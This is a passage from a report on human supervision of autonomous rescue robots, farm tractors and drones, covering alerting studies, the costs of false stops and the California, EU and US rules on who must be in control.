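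Existing robots may also be unsuited to autonomy. Kottege and colleagues had to fit stronger motors and better motor controllers to their tracked robots because the old motors had burned out several times. This happened when a track lost its grip and the software kept spinning it to get free. The researchers say that other machines designed for teleoperation have needed similar changes. A fire department that buys such a machine can't make it explore on its own just by installing new software.

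Even the best teams in the final found little more than half of the objects. In a practice run or the final, CERBERUS's robots had trouble with railway tracks, moving obstacles, traffic cones and a scaffolding pole. CERBERUS also launched a small drone to explore the cave, but it flew up into the area above the starting point and a safety pilot had to land it. A contest team can accept losses like these, but a rescue crew may have only one robot and no time to fetch another.

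The organizational reasons are probably just as important. Over about three years, CERBERUS spent 86 days on field tests in mines, caves and other sites, and tested its main systems every week. Two people trained as supervisor in the final year. Before each run, a crew of four had half an hour to prepare the robots. Few fire departments could spend that much time on equipment they might seldom use, and the engineers who wrote the software would rarely be at the scene.

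Teleoperation also makes it easier to assign responsibility. If an operator drives a robot into a wall, the department can find out what the operator saw and did. If the robot chose the route, the commander may have to answer for a decision that nobody at the scene made or could have stopped. Rules on drone pilots can also limit how many aircraft one person may fly.

Teleoperation is not always safer, because it depends on the radio link and a tired operator can drive badly. Tranzatto and colleagues cite a 2009 survey by Murphy and others, which concluded that underground work needs robots with navigation and mapping abilities developed for those conditions. A department that relies entirely on teleoperation can't search beyond radio range.

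### Adding autonomy to a rescue crew

A sensible crew would separate the commander's decisions from those of the supervisor and operators who control the robots. The commander could decide which areas are most urgent, where robots may go, and whether they may move rubble. The supervisor would turn these decisions into tasks for the robots and permissions to leave radio range. An operator could then take over one robot for a difficult maneuver while someone else checks reports of survivors. Anyone in the crew should be able to stop a robot, but only the supervisor or the current operator should be able to send it somewhere. Otherwise, two people under pressure could easily give it conflicting orders.

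In the contest, one person did all these jobs except the commander's, which is useful for testing autonomy but a poor model for staffing. Robinson and colleagues' results suggest that checking reports should be the first job given to someone else, because directing the robots delayed it. A second person could check reports without knowing how to drive the robots.

There is still little evidence that one person could run several robots in a real rescue. In the 2026 MOSAIC trial, one operator supervised a team of robots alone, but didn't have to look for survivors or work around rescuers and unstable rubble.

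For a department that now drives its robots by hand, the return to radio contact is probably the best function to automate first. It takes over only when nobody can drive, so unlike EMICS it wouldn't compete with the operator for control. The crew can practice it at any training site by switching off the radio. They should block the robot's way back in some of these exercises, since a blocked route defeated the winning team's robot.

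## Applying it to farms

Unlike rescue robots, farm robots usually work from an accurate map, repeat the same job row after row, and can stop without putting anyone in danger. Past records are therefore a better guide to how often they will need help, and a robot that loses its radio link can usually just wait. But a sprayer that stops has to shut its nozzles or it will drench one patch of crop, and a tractor that stops while crossing a road becomes a hazard.

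Few farms can afford someone who does nothing but watch robots, so the supervisor is usually busy with another job when a robot stops. In *Remote Observation of Field Work on the Farm* (2021), researchers relied on farm workers to switch on a set of tractor cameras. This took only about five minutes, but workers were reluctant to do it on hectic days, which were common in the growing season. Busy workers are likely to be reluctant to do safety checks too, so the machine should do these checks itself or be built so that it can't start until they are done.

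Mobile coverage on farms is also often poor, and other workers may be close to the machines, sometimes hidden by the crop.

### Orchard tractors with a remote supervisor

*A System for Semi-Autonomous Tractor Operations* describes an early design for this kind of supervision. A person teaches the job by driving the route, and the software divides the route among several tractors. A tractor that detects a person, animal or vehicle in its path stops until a supervisor tells it what to do. In an early test, the system drove seven kilometers in an orange grove.

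Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) and John Deere went on to build tractors that could mow and spray citrus groves by themselves. According to NREC's *Specialty Crop Automation*, grove staff monitored them remotely. Moorehead, Wellington and colleagues described the system in *Automating Orchards* (2012). Each tractor followed a fixed map using precise satellite positioning. As *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) explains, such a map doesn't show how the trees have grown, so a laser scanner helped the tractor stay between the rows. The software also built a grid of heights from the scanner's readings to distinguish the ground from obstacles.

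AgriTechTomorrow (2021) gives the radio supplier's account of a test with a single tractor. The radio carried small messages in real time so that the supervisor could always take control. It also carried large messages, mainly for images. This division is sensible because sending an image shouldn't delay a command to stop.

According to NREC's *Human Detection and Tracking in Agriculture*, the tractors drove more than 2,400 kilometers autonomously and were more productive than existing methods. These are the developers' own figures. The developers also acknowledge the main limitation, that the tractors couldn't reliably detect people who were lying on the ground or partly hidden by branches and weeds.

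A remote supervisor who looks at the pictures only when a tractor stops gives little protection against this failure. Until detection improves, people have to stay out of the rows where the tractors are working.

To help improve the detection of people on farms, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, released 76,000 labeled images of people and 19,000 images without people. The images come from an apple orchard and an orange grove, whereas earlier collections came mostly from streets and highways. Researchers can use them to measure separately how vegetation, distance and unusual poses affect a detector's performance.

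One person has also supervised three tractors in a peat bog. In *Development and Implementation of a Team of Robotic Tractors*, Johnson, Naffin and colleagues (2009) equipped the tractors to harvest peat moss and gave a team leader a remote interface to command and monitor them. The system carried out more than 100 test missions in one season, including three complete tests with the people who would use it. A bog is probably an easier place to start than an orchard because it has no rows of trees that could hide a worker.

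### Getting a busy supervisor's attention

*Distributed Multi-Level Supervision to Effectively Monitor the Operations of a Fleet* (Conesa-Muñoz, Gonzalez-de-Soto and colleagues, 2015) describes software that checks data from a fleet of farm vehicles in real time and notifies the user of a failure or a dangerous situation. The form of the notification matters because the user may be repairing a fence and not looking at a screen.

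*Examining Audio Communication Mechanisms for Supervising Fleets of Agricultural Robots* (Kamboj, Ji and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) compared four ways for robots to call for help. Thirteen people from the University of Illinois each supervised five simulated robots while solving word-search puzzles. In each run, the robots had 15 failures: five collisions with the crop, five obstacles they could drive around, and five problems that needed someone to come to the field.

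When a robot failed, the system identified it by a short phrase ("Error at red"), a full sentence, or a sound, such as a siren for the red robot and a violin for the purple one. The person chose a robot aloud, heard what was wrong and spoke the right command. The fourth version had no sound, so people had to look up at a screen to notice failures.

| Average result | Short phrases | Sounds | Full sentences | Silent screen |
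|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of diagnosing and fixing errors (out of 7) | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| How overwhelming it was (out of 7) | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Ranking (1 is best, 4 is worst) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Puzzle words found per minute | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

People clearly preferred short phrases. One participant said they would "never want a system to speak in full sentences", and people often tried to answer before a sentence had finished. But the differences in puzzle performance were far from significant (p = 0.78). This result doesn't support the paper's introduction, which lists better productivity as a finding.

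The study supports using short spoken alerts, but it doesn't show how many robots a farmer could supervise. There were 15 failures in about eight minutes, so someone had to answer a call roughly every 32 seconds, and a farmer interrupted that often couldn't do much other work. Each kind of failure also had a single correct answer, so people never had to judge an unclear picture. The speech recognition misheard some commands even in a quiet room, so a supervisor in a noisy tractor cab would need buttons as well.

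### When the supervisor has to walk

For a third of the failures in that study, the solution was to send someone. In *Traversing Supervisor Problem*, Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell (2022) consider which robot that person should walk to first. Their robots are small, cheap machines that drive between rows of crops to measure the plants. A fallen plant or dense weeds can block the way, and a remote operator can't clear them. The robots may also lack the bandwidth to send video.

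Walking to one robot changes the supervisor's distance to the others. Suppose one robot is stuck 4 minutes' walk to the west, and two more are stuck 5 and 6 minutes to the east. If the supervisor goes to the nearest first, the robots wait 4, 13 and 14 minutes, a total of 31. If the supervisor goes east first, they wait 5, 6 and 16 minutes, a total of 27.

Ji and colleagues' software plans a whole tour instead of one visit. It looks for the tour with the highest value:

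*value = total reward − μ × total walking time*

The reward for visiting a robot is the extra distance it is expected to travel if the supervisor frees it. The weight *μ* sets the value of the supervisor's time relative to the robots' work. The software sends the supervisor to the first robot on the best tour, then recalculates as the situation changes. It also gives priority to the robots with the most work left, because the job isn't finished until every robot is done.

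Tests of the method used simulated farms with five weed patterns. The table shows the average number of time steps needed to finish the field with the least reliable robots.

| Rule for the supervisor | 4 robots | 6 robots | 9 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the planned tour | 1,043 | 906 | 816 |
| Go to the nearest stuck robot | 1,060 | 929 | 858 |
| Go to the robot with the most left to do | 1,097 | 1,010 | 987 |
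| Go to the robot with the highest immediate value | 1,272 | 1,190 | 1,050 |

The planned tour was always fastest, but only 2% to 5% faster than going to the nearest robot, so a farmer without the software would lose little time by following that rule. The robots also spent longer waiting for help under the planned tour, which could waste energy.

The figures for the supervisor's time are more discouraging. With six of these robots, the supervisor was out in the field for 893 of the 906 time steps. Even with the most reliable robots in the study, the supervisor was out for 601 of 626. A supervisor this busy couldn't do any other job. Going from four robots to nine shortened the work by only 22%, because the robots had to share one rescuer.

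These results depend on the failure rates Ji and colleagues assumed, which were as high as 20% per step across the worst patches of weeds. A real robot that failed that often would be of little use. Before buying robots like these, a farmer should find out how often they get stuck and how many of those failures require someone to visit the robot.

### Pickers who call robots

On some farms, workers call robots for help. Strawberry pickers normally carry full trays to the end of the field themselves. *Predictive Scheduling of Collaborative Mobile Robots for Improved Crop-transport Logistics* (2021) describes robots that fetch the trays. Each robot straddles a bed of plants, with its wheels in the furrows on either side. A picker presses a button to request a robot, and a scheduling program decides where to send the robots.

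The researchers built up to a real harvest in stages. They first had robots respond to simulated requests in a campus field. Laboratory members then pushed instrumented carts along the rows and collected fake strawberries, so the carts carried real weight and produced real requests. Finally, six professional pickers working with two robots harvested part of a commercial field near Lompoc, California.

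The scheduler sent robots only to pickers who had pressed the button. Software that predicts when a tray will be full could send a robot without being asked, but the picker might be about to take a break or might prefer to walk. With the button, pickers decide whether to call a robot, and they don't have to direct it or know how to drive it.

Sharkawy (2021), in *Human-Robot Interaction*, describes an earlier strawberry trial in which pickers also requested a robot, but a nearby operator steered it to them by remote control. A trial like this is a good way to find out whether pickers want the service before building the autonomy, but it doesn't save much labor because each robot still needs a driver.

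### Driverless tractors in 2026

Much of the public information about commercial driverless tractors comes from the companies that make or use them. Southeast AgNet's *Autonomous Tractors Deployed in American Sugar Industry* (2026) reports that in May 2026 U.S. Sugar announced what it called the largest commercial deployment of autonomous tractors in its industry. According to U.S. Sugar's *Autonomous Farming Powers the Future of American Sugar*, the fleet has five John Deere tractors and was deployed after an 18-month pilot. The tractors prepare and cultivate sugarcane land in Florida for up to 24 hours a day. The company expects to take a decade to extend the technology across the 255,000 acres it farms.

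One operator oversees several of these tractors from a central command station. The companies don't give the exact number, but it would be five if that person has the whole fleet. ASI, which automated the tractors, writes in *Three U.S. Companies, One Autonomous Farming Solution* that the operator receives data from cameras and sensors on each machine, and that the company's existing field maps guide the tractors. ASI also writes that early results show one operator "increasing output several times over", but gives no supporting figures. Neither company explains what makes a tractor stop, who gets the alert, or how often stops happen, so outsiders can't judge how much work the operator has.

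A family farm in Kentucky applies the same idea on a smaller scale. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) describes how Quint Pottinger fitted a driverless kit to a tractor after three years of drought forced his family to cut costs. In spring 2026, Pottinger woke the tractor's computer by text message at about 5:30 a.m., checked its cameras and started the tractor by six. It planted corn until around midnight. A person still drives the combine at harvest. This is one farmer's account to a journalist, but it is useful evidence that someone can run such a machine without a company's staff doing it for them.

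Other manufacturers are automating more field tasks and machines. *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (Mark, 2026) describes a kit from Agco that can plan and carry out a simple field task from a map. The automation company Sabanto added support for a widely sold planter control system in November 2026 (*Sabanto Expands Autonomous Planting Capabilities*, High Plains Journal, 2026). Planting is harder to supervise than tillage because a blocked seed tube can leave a row empty while the tractor drives normally. The supervisor therefore needs alerts about the planter as well as the tractor.

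Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* reports that when John Deere's tractor stops for a possible obstacle, it sends images to several people who review them independently. If they all agree that nothing is there, they restart the tractor. The whole process takes about 23 seconds. The farmer hears about the stop only if the obstacle may be real. John Deere also advertises a phone app that lets the farmer start the machine with a swipe, watch live video, and receive alerts about its condition and the quality of its work.

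### One stop from start to finish

Suppose a tractor is tilling when its cameras pick up a dark shape 30 meters ahead. It could be a shadow, a fertilizer sack or a kneeling person. The response described below combines John Deere's procedure with some precautions that any maker could add.

1. **The tractor stops.** It halts well short of the shape, like the tractor in the earlier handover example, and waits with its brakes on.
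2. **It sends the evidence.** The message should include its position, the reason for stopping and pictures from more than one camera. In the remote observation study, all three camera views turned out to be important.
3. **Reviewers check the pictures.** If they all see a shadow, they can clear the tractor to continue. If any of them is unsure, the farmer gets an alert.
4. **The farmer decides.** If the shape is a sack, the farmer can send the tractor around it, which leaves a small patch untilled, or drive out and move it. If it's a person, the tractor has to stay where it is until that person has left.
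5. **The tractor checks again before it moves.** It should use new sensor readings and sound a horn first.

The last step is necessary because the pictures are already old. Someone walking at 1.4 meters per second covers about 32 meters in 23 seconds, so a person who was outside the picture could now be standing in front of the tractor. The clearance should also apply only to the shape that the reviewers saw. Otherwise, the software might ignore a worker who later stands in the same place.

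Having several reviewers check the same pictures helps less than it might seem to, because a branch that hides a person from one reviewer probably hides them from the others. If three reviewers each missed a person once in 100 pictures, all three would miss the same person as rarely as once in a million only if their mistakes were unrelated.

Driving out is dangerous because somebody else can start the tractor remotely while the farmer is in front of it. A switch on the outside of the tractor should block remote starts until the farmer has moved the sack, walked clear and released it. If the farmer reroutes the tractor instead, the picture has to show whether there is room for the implement, which may be several times wider than the tractor.

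A tractor without a signal can't send pictures or an alert, so the app should warn the farmer whenever a tractor has been out of contact for too long. Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit* describes a kit that uses a satellite link instead of relying on local mobile coverage. The kit also has radar and bumper bars, so the cameras aren't the only way to detect an obstacle.

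### What false stops cost

A false stop is one where nothing was in the way. Its cost depends mainly on who clears it. The following estimate assumes that:

- an hour of lost tractor time costs $100;
- an hour of anyone's time costs $30;
- three reviewers each spend the full 23 seconds on a stop;
- a farmer takes 5 minutes to notice an alert and 1 minute to check the pictures;
- the field is a 15-minute drive away, and the farmer spends 2 minutes there.

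| How someone clears the stop | Tractor waits | People's time | Cost per stop | Cost of 10 stops a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote reviewers | 23 seconds | 69 seconds | $1.21 | $12 |
| Farmer, by phone | 6 minutes | 1 minute | $10.50 | $105 |
| Farmer, by driving out | 22 minutes | 32 minutes | $52.67 | $527 |

At these rates, a driver would cost $300 for a ten-hour day. Six false stops a day would cost more than that if each needed a visit, even before counting the price of the kit. Ten such stops would take more than five hours of the farmer's day. False stops that a reviewer can clear without a visit would add little cost or time.

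Poor coverage moves stops from the cheapest row of the table to the most expensive. If one stop in five happens where the tractor has no signal and the farmer has to drive out, the average cost of a stop rises from $1.21 to about $11.50. Stops at night can also be expensive. If a tractor stops at nine in the evening and the farmer has gone to bed, it loses three hours by midnight, which costs $300 at the assumed $100 an hour. That rate may be much too low near the end of the planting season, when losing a night could delay planting until after rain.

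Making the tractor less sensitive to reduce false stops is usually a bad trade. As with Horvitz's threshold, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of a real obstacle exceeds the cost of a stop divided by the cost of hitting the obstacle. For a rock that would do $5,000 of damage, the threshold is about 1% if the farmer has to drive out, but only 0.02% with remote reviewers. Because remote review costs less, the tractor can stop for less likely obstacles.

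Even the most expensive kind of stop is worthwhile if there is a very small chance that the obstacle is a person. If a designer values avoiding a death at $10 million, a $53 stop is worthwhile when that chance is at least about 1 in 190,000. No detector can reliably estimate a probability that small, so the tractor should stop for anything that could plausibly be a person, whatever the stop costs. Farms can save money more safely by clearing stops faster, or by removing sacks and branches that would cause stops before work starts.

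### Adoption, coverage and trust

Driverless tractors are on sale and in use, but they still seem far from common on farms. According to Morgan, Pottinger was the first farmer in the United States to plant a whole crop with driverless tractors, and U.S. Sugar has only five of them. Orchard machines are at an earlier stage. In October 2026, Kubota and the automation company Agtonomy were still working toward a commercial release of their tractor for orchard and nut growers (Martin, 2026, *Kubota Boosts Smart Tractor Pilot Program*).

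FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026) covers a December report by Hexagon, which makes positioning equipment for such machines. Hexagon and the manufacturers it consulted say the main obstacles are cost, reliability, poor coverage, a lack of skills and farmers' skepticism. Hexagon has reason to overstate the benefits, so its list of obstacles is probably more trustworthy than the benefits it promises. FarmingUK has also reported that just 17% of farmers have a reliable mobile signal across their farms.

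Hexagon addresses poor coverage with equipment that processes information on board and keeps operating safely when the connection fails. This works until the tractor meets something unusual. If it stops for a shape it can't identify, someone has to look at the pictures, and without a signal that person has to go to the field. A farmer could start with the fields that have good coverage, or put up a radio relay where the tractor stops most often.

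According to the report, hybrid machines are likely to come first. The farmer would drive the tractor to the field, then switch it to autonomous work such as cultivation or drilling. This keeps a person in charge on roads and through gates, where stopping is least safe, and lets the farmer see the field just before the work starts. But each tractor needs a driver whenever it changes fields, which limits how many one person can run on a farm with small, scattered fields. The law can set tighter limits, as with California's rule on tractor operators and the EU's requirements for a supervisory function.

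There is less evidence on farmers' trust. Devitt (2021), in *Cognitive factors that affect the adoption of autonomous agriculture*, argues that trust depends on the machine's competence and its makers' integrity. A robot that gets stuck on a muddy path is frustrating, but the farmer can clear the path next time. Farmers may stop trusting a robot altogether if they can't understand its behavior or if its maker charges them for their own data. Devitt didn't test this argument with farmers. If it is right, they will forgive a fair number of false stops as long as the tractor shows them what it stopped for.

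Devitt also warns that farmers who leave the field to machines will know less about it. Someone driving a tractor notices weeds, wet patches and sick plants without looking for them. ASI argues nearly the opposite, that its system gives managers tillage data they never had before. Both could be true, since sensors record some things that a driver would miss, and a busy farmer may never look at the data. One compromise is for the farmer to drive the first pass in each field every season. The tractor could also learn its route from that pass, as in the early orchard design, and the farmer would see any new ditch or fallen branch before the tractor had to stop for it.

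## Meeting the legal rules on who must be in control

California's workplace safety rules require an operator at the controls of moving farm equipment. In Florida, U.S. Sugar has one operator in a command station overseeing several driverless tractors, which would break California's rules whenever an employee was working near the machines. The European Union's machinery rules allow a supervisor at a screen, and US rules for small drones require a pilot who can keep the aircraft in sight.

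### California's operator at the controls

The California rule is section 3441(b) of the state's workplace safety regulations. Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation* dates it to 1977 and quotes its main requirement that self-propelled equipment in motion must "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". According to Agri-Pulse, an agricultural news service, the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and stop drivers from jumping off moving machines, both of which had killed or injured field workers.

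The Mendocino Voice (2026), a local news site, describes a narrow exception. The operator may be up to 10 feet from the controls if the controls are easy to reach, the operator can see the machine's path and anyone nearby, and the machine goes no faster than 2 miles per hour. The tractor in the earlier handover example drove at 2.5 meters per second (5.6 miles per hour), so it wouldn't qualify.

The state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, whose seven members the governor appoints, writes these rules, and Cal/OSHA enforces them. In 2019 the board refused a request from equipment manufacturers to relax section 3441(b), because Cal/OSHA had found little research on the safety of autonomous machines. Monarch Tractor, a Californian company whose tractors can run with or without a driver, tried again in December 2021. The proposed decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards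 Board sets out the conditions Monarch offered to meet:

- The manufacturer tests the technology for 500 hours or a year with an operator on board. It then tests it for another 500 hours, covering all four seasons, with nobody on board and an operator on site who gets an alert whenever the tractor detects an obstacle.
- Any close call, incident or injury prevents the technology from advancing to the next stage.
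- The tractor can detect people and obstacles, and can't stray outside its working area.
- It has emergency stop buttons on both sides and at the rear, and signs at each entrance to the site warn people about it.
- It comes to a full stop before anyone gets within 7 feet (2.1 meters) of it.

To meet the 7-foot (2.1-meter) condition, the tractor in the handover example has to start braking when a person walking toward it is still almost 9 meters away. The tractor needs about 3 meters and 2.5 seconds to stop, and a person walking at 1.4 meters per second covers 3.5 meters in that time.

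The testing condition is weaker, because only the second 500 hours would be driverless. If accidents happen at random, 500 hours without one is compatible with a true rate as high as one every 170 hours or so, at the usual 95% confidence level. Barring any technology that has a close call also gives the manufacturer a reason not to record close calls.

Cal/OSHA recommended refusing the petition because the agency had too little data to conclude that an autonomous tractor was as safe as one with a human operator. The board's staff recommended setting up an advisory committee. *FWEDA* (2022), a notice about an equipment dealers' association that had supported the petition, reports that the board rejected it by 4 votes to 3 on 16 June 2022. The board told its staff to follow the results of a trial that Monarch was running under a temporary exemption from Cal/OSHA.

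Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California* reports that several board members objected to the trial because it hadn't involved farmworker unions or labor groups. Precision Farming Dealer (2022) adds that two of the critics had union affiliations. The complaint still had some merit, because workers on foot are the people a driverless tractor might hit, and they know better than an engineer where they kneel, rest and cross between rows.

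In August 2024 Cal/OSHA changed its position and told the board in a memo that farms could use driverless vehicles where no employees were present, because an empty field isn't a workplace under its jurisdiction. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban* notes that the board had gotten a new chair, Joseph Alioto, two months earlier. In November 2024 the board set up an advisory committee like the one its staff had recommended in 2022.

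It isn't always clear whether a field counts as empty. At a vineyard near Hopland, six robots treat the vines with ultraviolet light after dark. The county's agricultural commissioner told The Mendocino Voice that a person in the field controls such equipment, but that this kind of night work still fits the empty-field reading. Cal/OSHA hasn't confirmed this, and the field isn't empty if the person controlling the robots counts as an employee in the work area.

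Takeovers on site raise the same problem because, on a strict reading, a worker who walks in to free one stuck tractor ends the exemption for every driverless tractor working around them. A two-minute visit might stop five tractors instead of one. A team of tractors used in California therefore needs a single command that stops all of them and a check that everyone has left before they restart.

### Four options and very little data

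The committee met three times, most recently in August 2025. The board's staff then set out four options, which Agri-Pulse describes:

1. Allow only light, low-powered, slow machines to work near people.
2. Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, roughly as California does for driverless cars.
3. Require Cal/OSHA to approve each machine before commercial use, and require prompt reports of accidents and near misses.
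4. Leave the rule alone and rely on case-by-case exemptions.

The committee found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors in California or anywhere else, largely because accident reports don't distinguish them from ordinary tractors.

Growers argue that driverless machines save lives. Rollovers are the leading cause of fatal accidents on farms, and a driverless tractor has no driver to kill if it rolls over. Autonomous sprayers also keep people away from pesticides. These are good reasons to take people off tractors, but they don't address the danger to people on foot, which is what remains in dispute now that Cal/OSHA accepts driverless machines in empty fields. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau also points out that the ban covers farms but not parks or roadsides, where similar machines already run without a rider. The law is inconsistent, but the state could fix that by tightening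 the rules for parks.

Manufacturers and investors worry more about delay. Connie Bowen, a farm technology investor, argues that young companies raise about 18 months of funding at a time and would fail if they had to wait a year or more for a permit. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers thinks hundreds of applications could overwhelm Cal/OSHA. Both objections apply most strongly to the third option.

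Labor groups worry about the safety of workers near the machines and about job losses, though Cal/OSHA has no authority over the latter. Rob Carrion of Operating Engineers Local 3, who served on the committee, wants more information about incidents and near misses. John Shutske, a safety researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and other experts want several layers of protection, including design standards, devices that record near misses, virtual boundaries, rules for notifying workers, and a final performance review of any model that will work near people.

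The emphasis on near misses makes sense because serious injuries are too rare for a small trial to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that a machine injures someone less than once in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours without an injury. That is a year's work for 300 tractors running 1,000 hours each. Near misses happen more often, so they would reveal a bad design much sooner.

Miiller told The Mendocino Voice that the process had reached an impasse because unions wanted data from Californian farms and the law prevents anyone from collecting it. This is only partly right, since Monarch got an exemption for a trial, and a grower can test a tractor's detection on mannequins in an empty field. But tests with mannequins can't show how workers behave once they have spent months beside a machine and stopped paying attention to it. A trial with an observer, as in the second option, could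 show this, provided workers help plan the trial and the observer can stop the machine.

The board can no longer expect much evidence from Monarch, which filed notices in November 2025 that it was laying off 97 workers. The California Farm Bureau's *Agricultural Technology* (2026) reports that farm groups and manufacturers took their case to the governor's office and legislative leaders in early 2026. The 1977 requirement was still in place on 31 August 2026. The Mendocino Voice found that the board had not begun formal rulemaking by then and that none of its agendas that year had included autonomous equipment.

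### What ISO 18497 adds

The Farm Bureau wants California to accept machines that meet international safety standards. The main one for farm machines is ISO 18497, from the International Organization for Standardization. Its 2018 version sets design principles for "highly automated agricultural machines". Broadly, such a machine must detect people and obstacles, stay within its working area, and reach a safe state when something goes wrong.

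The Californian board's staff noted that the 2018 version sets no specific benchmarks. Two tractors could both follow its principles even if one detected a crouching worker at 30 meters and the other only at 10. A regulator would still have to settle questions like those the staff listed for an advisory committee, which include how reliably a machine must detect workers in its path, what must happen before it restarts, how owners should test its sensors, and who supervises it.

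In 2024 a four-part version of ISO 18497 replaced the 2018 standard, with separate parts on machine design, obstacle protection, operating zones and verification. The verification part strengthens the growers' case, because a regulator could ask for test results as well as a promise of good design. But the standard is voluntary for manufacturers, so a tractor that meets it still needs an operator at the controls if local law requires one.

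### The EU's supervisor at a screen

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive that made a driver or operator responsible for a machine's movement. The consolidated text of 29 May 2026 includes one amendment, which concerns goods needed in a crisis and doesn't change the requirements for supervising autonomous machines.

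Under the regulation, a driver is responsible for a machine's movement and may steer it by remote control. A supervisor oversees an autonomous machine that performs its own essential safety functions. These legal roles resemble those of the operator and the supervisor in a robot team.

Section 3.2.4 of Annex III requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function "where relevant". This function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its working area. The machine must also alert the supervisor to any unforeseen or dangerous situation, present or impending, that requires them to intervene.

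The supervisor may use the supervisory function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands may work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and while its protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

Other parts of Annex III put most of the responsibility for avoiding accidents on the machine's design. The machine must work inside a protected enclosure or detect people, animals and obstacles nearby, or both if the risk assessment requires it. It must also perform its safety functions by itself, even while carrying out a supervisor's order.

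The list of permitted commands does not include steering. If a driverless machine stops at a fertilizer sack and the supervisor wants to steer it around the sack, they would apparently have to switch to a separate remote-control mode and become the driver. In that mode, the machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, or if it receives no validation signal within a set time. The handover changes the person's legal role as well as who has control, so the screen should make the change obvious. It's less clear whether a supervisor could tell the machine to find its own way around the sack.

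Read literally, the condition about seeing the working area would block a remote stop command when the camera fails, which can't be what the drafters wanted. A designer can avoid the problem by making the machine stop itself as soon as the supervisor loses the camera view.

If "active" means that the supervisor is connected, an autonomous machine has to stop whenever the radio link fails. This would rule out equipment that keeps a farm machine working through gaps in coverage. It could also rule out a rescue robot that explores beyond radio range, as the winning team's robots did in the DARPA final. The regulation excludes machines specially designed for military or police use, but not those for fire and rescue services. Manufacturers may argue that "where relevant" gives them some freedom. Unless the authorities agree, it would be safer to design the machine to stop.

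The regulation doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise. The supervisor doesn't have to watch each machine continuously, so they can look at one while others work. But they must have a full view of a machine before restarting it, and any remote control must clearly identify the machine it commands. If five machines stop together, the supervisor will probably have to check and restart them one by one.

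The regulation excludes agricultural and forestry tractors that come under Regulation 167/2013, the EU's approval rules for such vehicles, but it covers machinery mounted on them. A driverless version of an approved tractor could therefore be excluded while the sprayer mounted on it is covered. A light vineyard robot that doesn't count as a tractor under the approval rules would also be covered, even if it does the same job as a tractor. A manufacturer should determine its machine's legal category before designing the supervisor's screen.

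The EU regulation sets requirements for the machine's design, whereas California's rule applies to workplaces. A farmer who uses a compliant machine in the EU may still have to meet other requirements, because each EU country can add its own to protect workers. Those requirements can't force changes to a machine that complies with the regulation.

### Rescue drones and the pilot's line of sight

In the United States, small drones mostly fly under Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration's rules, which dates from 2016. As CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains, the pilot or a network of observers must keep the drone in view throughout the flight. Section 107.35 also forbids a person to pilot more than one drone at a time. Four drones therefore need four pilots, even if each drone flies its search pattern by itself and its pilot has almost nothing to do.

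The agency can waive either limit for an applicant who shows that the flights will be safe. But each operator needs an individual waiver, and CSIS points out that the area to inspect after a disaster may stretch for dozens of miles. A pilot who can keep a drone in view for half a kilometer in each direction would need 48 separate positions to inspect 48 kilometers (30 miles) of flooded river. A rescue service that expects to need a waiver should apply long before a flood.

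In August 2025 the agency proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. It would replace waivers and exemptions with standing rules for low-altitude flights, including those for farming and public safety (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*, 2025). The agency sent the final version to the White House's regulatory office on 10 July 2026 without making its content public (Harrison, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, 2026). It was still under review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline for issuing it (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026).

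Pilots and regulators have yet to settle whether drones or crewed aircraft must give way. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to yield to drones. The agency asked for further comments on this in January 2026, and government auditors later found gaps in its plans for preventing collisions. Whatever the final rule is, a helicopter pilot can't give way to a drone they don't know about, so an incident commander should keep helicopters and drones in separate areas or at separate heights.

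### Where each regime puts the person

Even where the law lets one person oversee several machines, that person may not be able to cope with them, so the designer still has to measure fan-out. If the law allows only one machine per person, a higher fan-out won't reduce the number of people needed unless the regulator grants an exemption.

| Regime | Where the person must be | What they must be able to do | May one person oversee several machines? |
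|---|---|---|---|
| California, with employees present | At the controls, or within 10 feet of them under the exception for slow machines | Control the machine; under the exception, also see its path and anyone nearby | No, in practice, without an exemption |
| California, in an empty field | Anywhere, under Cal/OSHA's 2024 memo | The operator rule doesn't apply | Yes |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Anywhere with a direct or camera view of the working area when giving a command | Receive information and alerts; stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position | Yes, with no stated limit |
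| US drones under Part 107 | Where the pilot or observers can see the drone | Fly the drone and keep it in view | No, unless the agency grants a waiver |
| US drones under Part 108, not yet issued on 3 December 2026 | Out of sight of the drone, if the final rule follows the proposal | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |

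## Testing whether the arrangement works

A robot team can meet every legal requirement and still fail the first time two robots need help at once. Testers can find many such failures beforehand if they recreate the conditions in which handovers usually go wrong. They should add one difficulty at a time, so they can tell which one made the results worse.

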